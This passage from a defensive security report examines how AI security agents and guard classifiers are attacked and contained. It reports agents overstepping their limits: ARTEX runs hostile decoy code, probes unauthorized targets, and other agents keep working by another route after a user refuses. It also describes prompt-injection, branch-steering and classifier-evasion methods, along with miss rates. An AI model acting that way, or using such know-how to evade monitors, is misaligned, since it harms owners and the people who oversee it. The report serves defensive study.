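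CAI already marked replies from servers as data, but this did not protect it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suggest that the marking led the model to treat the content as trustworthy, though they did not test this. They then added filters on what the agent reads, checks on the commands it runs and a block on saving certain kinds of script. They also recommend a sandbox, which CAI users start with a command. With these defences in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded.

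Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and he and Rynning tested the defences only on 14 attacks they already knew, repeating each one ten times. None of the 140 attempts succeeded. Even for similar attacks, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% if the attempts were independent, or up to about 19% if each attack counts as one observation. An adaptive attacker would look for something the filters miss. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the defences fragile and expect new model abilities to open ways around them.

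*Red teaming the AI red team*, a slide deck on attacks against these agents, lists what an intruder could gain: lasting access to the machine, the tester's keys, control of the agent for attacks on others, and the results of other penetration tests. Those results could be especially valuable because they may describe weaknesses that the tester's other clients have not yet fixed.

The slides use PentAGI, another testing agent, as an example. *CVE-2026-18593* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a sandbox flaw in PentAGI. The entry lists the flaw as low severity and hard to exploit, and records that the maker did not respond to the report.

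### ARTEX

ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing tool, appeared in July 2026. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) explains that a user names a target and a goal, and the tool's agents plan and carry out the attack, so even people with few computer skills can use it. The FBI named criminal attacks that include the theft of roughly 67,000 people's personal records from financial firms in South Korea.

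In late November, two security companies separately showed that a target could take over the ARTEX agent attacking it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes both tests. NebuSec built six decoy web services and ran ARTEX against each three times with a DeepSeek model and three times with GPT-5.6. NebuSec's code ran on the ARTEX system in 33 of the 36 runs, once after 27 seconds. The company then used what it had learned to build a seventh decoy, which worked in all eight of its runs.

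These attacks succeeded without prompt injection. The agent ran hostile code while doing ordinary work, such as copying a repository or opening a backup. In some cases it recognised the risk but went ahead because the decoy offered working credentials. NebuSec also planted eight direct orders, and the agent downloaded seven but carried out none. As in Canale's log tests, a model that ignores planted orders can still be misled.

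NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, so 33 in 36 does not estimate how often a decoy would catch real criminals. But its standard for success was strict. According to Marc David, a run counted only if four different test tasks finished on the ARTEX system.

The other company, the Danish consultancy Baldur Security, documented a single run with the model GLM-5.3. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) reports that the agent first refused to run his program and asked whether it was a trap, but ran it after a series of misleading error messages. The refusal didn't last because the server could keep replying until the agent gave in. A fixed rule against running downloaded programs outside a sandbox would have blocked the program every time.

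In the version NebuSec tested, all of ARTEX ran in one container, a lightweight kind of sandbox. The container held the operator's model key and database password, and the key that signs logins to the control panel. Every command ran with full administrator rights inside the container and could connect freely to the internet. Neither company showed a way to escape the container to the computer running it, so that computer may have been protected. But an intruder could steal the operator's keys without leaving the container. Joensen points to Strix, another open-source testing tool, as an example of proper sandboxing.

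NebuSec warns that using these flaws to hack back at criminals without permission is illegal in many countries. Legitimate testers who use ARTEX also face a legal risk, because they may attack only systems their client has authorised. A third team, Café Security Research, reviewed the source code and found that ARTEX applies this limit to its own records but not to the commands its agents run. ARTEX also skips the approval step built into the software it runs on. Joensen found that the agent readily considered companies that merely looked related to the target, and in his test it began preparing to scan its own control panel.

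## Automated blocking and deletion turned against the owner

A security tool can harm its owner without running any of the attacker's code. If it wrongly labels something as malicious and acts on that label, it may block customers, cut a working server off from the network or delete files the owner needs. An attacker who knows what triggers these actions can provoke them.

### Allergy attacks

In the early 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote their own rules for blocking worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. These systems collected suspicious traffic, looked for a pattern the samples shared (a signature), and blocked all traffic that matched it.

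Chung and Mok (2006) showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* that an attacker could turn a system that generates blocking signatures against the network it protected. The system builds its signatures from suspicious traffic, so an attacker who sends that traffic can influence them. If the attacker's samples share a feature with ordinary requests, the system may block both. For example, a signature that matched requests for a web shop's checkout page would stop all the shop's sales. Testing each new signature on a sample of normal traffic would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would not show whether the signature blocks pages the shop has not yet published.

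These systems inferred rules from examples, as machine learning does, and Chung and Mok noted that the problem had already come up in machine learning as "detraining". Detectors that retrain on outside data have the same weakness today. Attackers can poison that data so that the detector learns to block harmless traffic as well as to ignore attacks.

### Security products that deleted the wrong files

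The security company SafeBreach (2022) tested 11 endpoint products, which run on individual computers and often delete or quarantine malicious files automatically. An attacker logged in as an ordinary user could make six of them delete data that the user had no permission to delete. With the two vulnerable Microsoft products, the attacker could delete only whole folders, not individually chosen files. The attack could remove system files and leave a computer unable to start.

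The products correctly detected the planted file but deleted it only after a delay, during which the user could change what they would delete. They then used their own high privileges on the wrong target, an example of the confused deputy problem. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this, because the detection was already correct. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the maker of Avast and AVG released fixes before SafeBreach published its findings.

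AI agents can lengthen the gap between alert and action. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent that investigates alerts in Google Security Operations starts five minutes after an alert by default, then takes about a minute on average and at most 20 minutes. By then, a laptop may have left the office and another may have taken its network address. Before acting, the software should confirm that the target is still the same file, account or machine.

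### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attacker, caused the July 2024 outage. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of those running Windows.

The update contained new rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Nobody had noticed, because the earlier rules and the tests accepted anything in the 21st position. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list and crashed. Because it ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

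CrowdStrike describes the rules as "separate and distinct" from its AI. It shipped its AI models in full software releases, which went through Microsoft's certification tests, but sent out the rules as data between releases. When the maker of an AI product changes its model or prompt from the cloud, the update is more like those rules. It can change the tool's behaviour for every customer at once without changing its code.

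### What current products do without approval

Microsoft's Defender products include a feature called automatic attack disruption. It uses several kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, to decide which devices and accounts an attacker controls. It can then block a device's communications or disable a user's account without waiting for approval. A preview version can also isolate a device for a limited time. Staff can undo all of these actions, but according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer must open a support case to turn the feature off.

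Microsoft puts its confidence in containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. This figure is a precision, so at most about one action in 100 should be wrong. Precision could fall if attackers provoked false alarms. If 990 of 1,000 containments are correct and attackers then provoke 200 more wrong ones, precision drops to 990 out of 1,200, or 82.5%, even though the models haven't changed.

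Google's triage agent has only search and analysis tools, but customers can connect its verdict to a playbook, a prepared series of response steps. In an example from Google's *Agentic Automation*, a "true positive" verdict leads straight to steps such as isolating a computer or blocking a user, whatever the agent's confidence. A "false positive" verdict closes the alert only if confidence is high, and otherwise goes to an analyst. The example therefore has no confidence check to prevent a mistaken "true positive" from isolating a computer. Customers can add one, but many people copy examples unchanged.

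CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR* also lets customers choose a setting for each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution, and Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentix* lets them require approval for high-impact actions.

### When a tool should act on its own

A tool should act without a person only when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected loss from a wrong action. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *W* the extra damage a real attack does while the tool waits for an analyst, and *H* the harm from acting when there is no attack. By the same reasoning as for the web shop's blocking threshold, the tool should act if

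*p* > *H* / (*H* + *W*)

*W* excludes damage after the wait, because an analyst can still stop the attack then. *W* is larger at night if nobody is on duty. The table applies the rule to the web shop, using invented costs.

| Action | Harm if wrong (*H*) | Loss from waiting (*W*) | Act alone if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address for ten minutes | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Quarantine a file | $50 | $500 | 9% |
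| Isolate the payment server | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |
| Delete a file that has no backup | $20,000 | $500 | 98% |

A ten-minute block makes sense even if most alerts are false. Deleting a file requires near certainty, and even then quarantine is better because it stops the file from running just as well and keeps a copy. Deletion adds almost no protection and risks a much larger loss.

Attackers can lower *p* by provoking false alerts. Suppose a maker's customers together see 100 alerts a month about payment servers, and 80 are real. At 80%, automatic isolation is justified. Attackers then provoke 150 false alerts, so only 80 of 250 are real and *p* falls to 32%. Isolating a server now costs an expected $13,600 per alert, compared with $9,600 for waiting. The tool may still report the same high scores, because the attackers designed the false alerts to score high.

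Attackers can also raise *H* by choosing the target and the moment. If an hour offline costs three times as much on the busiest shopping day, the harm from wrongly isolating the payment server rises to $60,000 and the threshold rises from 40% to 67%. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so an attacker who shares that address can send hostile requests and get everyone behind it blocked, even though the tool classified the requests correctly. With 100 customers behind the address, *H* is $500 instead of $5, and the threshold rises from 1% to 50%.

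### Defaults that limit the damage

Temporary blocks are a good default because a mistaken block expires on its own. But an attacker who triggers a new block every ten minutes can keep a customer out all day, so repeated blocks should need a person's approval. Reversing an action doesn't undo all its effects. Releasing a server from isolation restores the service but not the lost sales. A quarantined file is recoverable only while the copy is safe, and SafeBreach's attack could delete the quarantine folder too.

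A cap on the number of machines a tool can isolate limits the cost of a single bad decision. If a company has 2,000 computers and wrongly isolating one costs $200, isolating them all costs $400,000, while a cap of 20 limits the loss to $4,000. The cap should also apply to the total isolated each hour, or an attacker could get around it by triggering many separate alerts. Real ransomware may spread to more than 20 machines, so a tool that reaches its cap should call someone immediately.

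Some assets, such as the payment server and an emergency administrator account, need protection from the tool. If the tool disabled every administrator's account, nobody could log in to reverse the mistake. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment but advises against it, because exclusions weaken protection against serious attacks. An intruder on an excluded machine could work there undisturbed. Limiting the tool to narrower actions on these assets, such as blocking one suspicious connection, is often better than excluding them entirely.

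Updates should also reach customers in stages. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending new rules to a small group of computers first, and to larger groups only if no problems such as crashes or a jump in false alarms appeared. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the rules. If 1% of the affected computers had received the faulty update first and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging delays protection against new attacks, so urgent rules may need shorter waits between stages. A model can begin to miss attacks without crashing anything, so the maker also has to test it with known attacks at each stage.

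Makers also need to test how customers would return to the previous version. A computer that keeps crashing may not be able to download a fix, and after CrowdStrike's update, Microsoft had to publish instructions for manual repair. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. A safer product would keep the last working version on the computer and restore it automatically after repeated crashes.

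### When human approval helps

Asking a person to approve an action first may not prevent wrong actions, because people often rely too much on automated advice, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias has led people in aviation and monitoring work both to miss problems that a system didn't flag and to follow its incorrect advice. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

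Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers using the coding agent. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

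Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on whether approving every command by hand is safer. The study doesn't show how well either method would catch a well-disguised command like the one in Friendly Fire, which got past auto mode.

People did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve actions one at a time still allowed 40.3% of the prompted actions that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants, rules written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

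Part of the problem is that approval prompts can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

Review works better when people have fewer decisions to make and can check them easily. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run single commands. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance.

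Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, applied the idea of easy checking in a university's SOC. Their read-only assistant gave analysts its evidence in the format they already used, and later added screenshots of each lookup. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. The reuse rate doesn't show how many errors analysts would catch, because it could reflect either good output or too much trust. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how the presentation of an AI's confidence affects analysts when one kind of mistake is much more serious than another.

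A sensible default is therefore to ask for approval only when an action is hard to reverse or affects many people, and to show the target, the evidence and the likely effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. One software practitioner interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If an analyst refuses to isolate the payment server, the refusal should also cover any other command that would take it offline.

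## Limiting what a misled tool can do

A refusal like that holds only if something other than the model enforces it. Attackers misled every kind of tool in the tests described so far, so a careful maker assumes they will succeed again and asks what damage would follow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this damage the "effective blast radius", meaning the harm that remains possible when all the controls are working.

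### What ordinary controls stop

**Read-only access** prevents a misled agent from changing a firewall rule, deleting a log or disabling an account, but the agent could still leak data, such as customer records, through a link in its report. OpenAI also warns that an update may add write actions to a previously read-only connector, so a secure default keeps new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

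**Separate, short-lived credentials** limit how much a stolen key can open and for how long. CodeRabbit's server held keys to a million repositories, but it needed access to only one at a time. A trusted service outside the model's reach can issue a key for one task and one system. A misled agent can still misuse that key while it is valid. Stopping the agent may not cancel a key that another service already holds, and cancelling the key doesn't stop work in progress, so responders need to be able to do both.

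**A sandbox without network access** contains a hostile program, but the agent's answer still has to leave the sandbox. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that runs Python code on database query results. A sandbox protects the company's other systems from that code, but private data can still get out in the charts and figures the agent returns.

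**Fixed output fields** limit how much information an attacker can pass through the model. A field with *n* possible values carries at most

log₂(*n*) bits

If a triage model chooses one of three verdicts and one of four priorities, it has 12 possible outputs, or about 3.6 bits per alert. That is too little to carry a password or a new instruction, although a thousand alerts could carry about 450 bytes to someone who could read them all. But an attacker who wants to hide an intrusion only needs to change the verdict from "malicious" to "benign", which takes one bit.

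**Authorisation by ordinary code** checks each action against rules that the model can't change. It blocked every unsafe request in Santos-Grueiro's tests. OpenAI advises placing these checks as close as possible to the system they protect, so that an agent that tries another route to the firewall still faces the same rules. OpenAI treats a second model's opinion as advice, which should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. Even with perfect authorisation, the model may still request a permitted action for a bad reason.

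### CaMeL

These controls limit the agent as a whole. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also limits what each piece of data can influence. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

Suppose an analyst at the web shop asks for a summary of the logs behind the latest alert. A "privileged" model sees the analyst's request and a description of the available tools, but no logs. It writes a short program, here in simplified form:

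```
alert = get_latest_alert()
logs = read_logs(alert.machine)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these logs", logs)
send_message("on-call analyst", summary)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program line by line. It stores the logs in a variable that the privileged model never reads. On the third line, it passes them to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the summary. The interpreter attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it, and the summary inherits the logs' record. Before the last line sends anything, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the recipient and the records, and allows or denies the call.

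An attacker's log entry can therefore distort the summary, but it can't add a line to the program or change the recipient. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the logs, a policy could deny the call because the address came from an untrusted source.

Untrusted data can still affect which of a program's existing steps run, and triage consists mostly of choosing between such steps. For example, a triage program might isolate a machine if the quarantined model's verdict is "malicious". A log entry can't add that step, but it can determine whether the step runs by influencing the verdict. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "branch steering", and CaMeL's guarantee doesn't rule it out.

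The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over the messaging service Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated this instruction as data. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to a third agent. That agent took the whole request as instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

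*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports another gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program makes that change. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public and reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built their own system on machine-checked proofs to exclude such leaks.

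### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions the data may affect. CaMeL does this with a plan fixed from the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES uses one label for whether a piece of data is trusted and another for who may read it.

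When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, into a new one, *z*, the labels follow fixed rules:

*z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Under the second rule, only people who may read both originals may read the result. If the SOC and the server team may read a log, and the SOC and the billing team may read a customer record, then only the SOC may read a report based on both.

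Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an action with serious effects only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

A simple agent would soon become useless under the first policy, because everything it decided after reading a single log line would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results into variables and showing the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. A policy can make an exception for very short answers, such as yes or no, because one bit can hardly contain an instruction.

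### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, along with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. The table shows the main results for FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The task figures are averages over the four environments in runs without attacks.

| Agent tested by Costa and colleagues | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
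|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss, and its lead over the ordinary agent with checks roughly doubled when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model.

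The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A maker of security tools has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must work out whether an outsider can write to each field of every log. If it wrongly marks the browser field as trusted, the policy will let the attacker's text through.

CaMeL has a similar drawback. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, with its policies on and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policies halved the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

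Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark for groups of agents and ran 949 tasks under attack on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% with separate CaMeL agents, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The test used only the benchmark's standard attacks, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show how it would do against an adaptive attacker.

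On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The test used no policies, so the loss came from the design itself. Most failures occurred because a result showed that another step was needed after the agent's program was already fixed.

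In an investigation, the right next step often depends on what the agent has already found, since an odd login on one server is a reason to look at another. The same is true of only 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo, but 44% of the banking tasks. Alert triage is probably closer to banking, so a SOC should expect to lose more than the averages.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons make the secure designs look worse than they are. Many real products require a person's approval for every action with serious effects, while an agent with labels needs approval only when an action breaks a policy. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every such action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, which they built on FIDES, completed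 59.1%. Prudentia's planning model is given the policies in advance, so it can look for a plan that complies with them.

Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person makes one decision instead of ten. This works well for a colleague's email but is dangerous for a log, because an analyst who endorses a poisoned entry gives it authority over everything the agent does next. The security results also depend on people rejecting every malicious request, which most testers in Anthropic's study failed to do.

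### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose narrower agents built on the principle that untrusted input, once read, must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
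|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't interpret what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any results | Change the content that those actions use |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
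| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Mislead the model through the retrieved results |

Map-reduce suits a large batch of log entries because a planted entry could change the verdict on itself but not on the others. But it can miss attacks that are visible only across entries. One failed login means little, but 200 failed logins for different accounts from the same address suggest that someone is guessing passwords. Ordinary code can count such entries.

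Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An alert-triage agent may be able to read logs, query an internal database and isolate machines. Removing its access to logs would defeat its purpose, and without the database it would have too little information to judge an alert. The natural default is to remove its ability to isolate machines. The agent then investigates and proposes an action, and a person or another reliable check decides whether to carry it out.

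Meta says the rule is not meant to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. Treating misinformation as less serious makes sense for an email assistant, but not always for a SOC tool, where a false "benign" verdict may be all the attacker wants.

### One log entry, two setups

Suppose an intruder has broken into the shop's web server, and a detection classifier raises an alert about that machine. The intruder has also sent a request with text planted in the browser field, meant to make the triage agent isolate the payment server, send customer records to an outside address and dismiss the alert as approved maintenance. The table compares the agent's permissions in a permissive setup and in a secure default.

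| Permission | Permissive setup | Secure default |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Read, edit and delete any log | Read the logs linked to the alert |
| Database | Run any query with an administrator's login | Run four prepared queries about machines and their owners |
| Keys | One permanent key, stored where the agent runs | A separate key for each service, valid for 15 minutes and hidden from the model |
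| Network | The whole internet | The log system and the database only |
| Isolation | Any machine | Only the machine in the alert, with a person's approval if it is critical |
| Alerts | Close any alert | Recommend a verdict and a priority |
| Report | Free text with working links | Fixed fields, with log lines that ordinary code copies in |

In the permissive setup, one model reads the log entry and controls all the tools. If the text misleads the model, it uses the administrator's login to look up the customer records and sends them to the outside address, which nothing blocks. It then isolates the payment server, which stops the shop's sales. It also closes the alert, so nobody looks for the intruder, who is still on the web server.

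In the secure default, the planning model writes its program before anyone opens the log. The program fetches the log lines, looks up the machine's owner, gets a verdict from a quarantined model and requests isolation if the verdict is "malicious". Even if the planted text completely misleads the quarantined model, that model can't query the database or contact the outside address because it has no tools. None of the four prepared queries returns customer records anyway. The program gets the machine's name from the alert, which the intruder's text can't change, and the isolation service would reject a request to isolate the payment server.

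The attack still achieves its third aim. "Benign" is a permitted verdict, so the quarantined model returns it. The program then skips the isolation step, which leaves the intruder on the web server even though every component has followed its rules.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem in FIDES. For example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could allow an action only if every value it uses is trusted, but a SOC can't apply that policy to every action because its verdicts have to draw on untrusted logs.

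### Containing a false verdict

Besides checking explanations against its maintenance records and counting separate origins of evidence, the shop can limit the effect of a false verdict by letting the agent, by default, raise an alert's priority but not lower it. The alert about the web server would then stay in the queue at its original priority, and an analyst would still find the intruder, though later than the agent could have.

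That rule is expensive, because the main reason to buy a triage agent is to have it dismiss false alarms. A compromise is to let it dismiss alerts and have analysts recheck a random sample. If they recheck 5% of dismissed alerts, the chance of catching an attack that produced *k* wrongly dismissed alerts is

1 − 0.95^*k*

The chance that the sample includes at least one of an intruder's alerts is 5% if they trigger one alert and about 40% if they trigger ten. Sampling therefore works reasonably well against an intruder who triggers many alerts, but poorly against one who triggers a single alert. For alerts about the payment server, the shop might not allow automatic dismissal at all.

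Attackers can still provoke false alarms to get healthy machines isolated. Designers can limit that harm by requiring approval before the tool isolates a critical server and by using actions that are easy to reverse.

Some mistakes involve the order of steps, which a check on one action at a time can miss. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a SOC agent, such as confirming which machine is affected before isolating it, and resolving or escalating every ticket it opens. Their system, CaMeLoT, works out the paths a plan could take and tests the rules on all of them before any tool runs. The researchers changed a safe plan into seven unsafe ones, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The comparison favored CaMeLoT because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, but a SOC does need such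 rules.

### What the secure setup costs

These designs complete fewer tasks and are also slower. *ToolFence* (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo and found CaMeL significantly slower than those that only filter text or adjust the prompt. Waiting for human approval also adds delay.

Much of the engineering work falls on the maker. In CaMeL, the planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so someone must describe the exact format of everything each tool returns. Someone also has to label the data, write the policies and update both when a log format changes. A maker can do most of this once for all its customers. If it leaves the work to them, many will run the agent without labels or policies.

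Customers also have reasons to loosen secure defaults. Suppose an analyst tracking an intruder needs a query that the agent isn't allowed to run. The quickest solution is to give the agent an administrator's login, and once the agent works with it, nobody has a pressing reason to take it away. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight.

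Users also directly ask agents to skip safeguards. In another test by Nikolaou and colleagues, the user said time was short and told the agent to isolate a computer without the required approval. The simplified CaMeL allowed the plan because it had no approval rule and CaMeL treats the user's instructions as trusted. CaMeLoT rejected it because its approval rule applied regardless of what the user said.

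Temporary permissions are one way to reduce this pressure. The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant a permission only when a task needs it and revoke it straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring work. Triage is recurring work, so a maker can build its routine queries into the default permissions and reserve temporary ones for unusual requests. When the agent blocks a request, it should tell the analyst which rule applied and who can approve an exception. The analyst at two in the morning could then get permission to run the fifth query for an hour without giving the agent an administrator's login.

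## AI filters that guard other AI, and how their robustness is tested

Fixed permissions can't cover every request an agent will make, and people asked to approve the rest soon stop reading them closely. Many developers therefore add a guard model, which screens the inputs, outputs or proposed actions of another model. A guard model is itself an AI security tool, and attackers can influence what it reads. The web shop's agent could have a guard model in any of three places.

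| Position | What the guard reads | What it might stop | How an attacker can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the input | Log lines, files, web pages | Text planted in the browser field | The attacker wrote the text |
| After the output | The agent's summary | A link to a phishing page | The summary may repeat the planted text |
| Before an action | The proposed command | A firewall rule that lets an intruder in | The planted text may have led the agent to propose the command |

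A guard that checks a model's input processes the largest amount of hostile material. Placing the guard before an action reduces that amount, but the guard then has to determine whether the user wanted the action.

### The approval classifiers in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two guards. One scans the files, web pages and other results that the agent's tools return. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, this guard passes it on with a warning. The other, an approval classifier, reviews actions before they run. Claude Code skips this review for tools that only read and for edits inside the project folder, which developers can check and reverse.

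The approval classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad command. It also withholds tool results because they can contain text written by attackers. This makes the classifier harder to mislead but leaves it with less evidence. For example, if the agent runs a script from a downloaded library, the classifier receives the command but not the script's contents.

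The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first blocked, using written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two together.

That improvement came with more missed cases. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

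Codex confines its agent to a sandbox, and a reviewer model judges only the agent's requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied seven.

| Published error rate | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
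|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Misses when the agent exceeds its task | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Misses in synthetic attack tests | 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to leak data | 0.7% of prompt injections in three categories |

The two columns don't show which product is safer. OpenAI calculated its false-alarm rate only from requests to leave the sandbox, and counted a request as legitimate if the user approved it, though users often approve without much thought. The 0.7% miss rate covers running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as deleting or altering data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. They explain that the reviewer allowed those actions mostly because the actions weren't serious enough to block. They also report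 that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees.

### When two guards make the same mistake

The Friendly Fire attack, which the AI Now Institute designed for Claude Code, also got past Codex's approval classifier, even though a different company made Codex's agent, model and classifier. A guard can miss the same attacks as the model it protects, especially if both come from the same company. When Anthropic described Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the agent models that Friendly Fire misled.

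Suppose a company uses two guards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second guard adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *ρ* between their errors. For two guards with the same miss rate *m*,

share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

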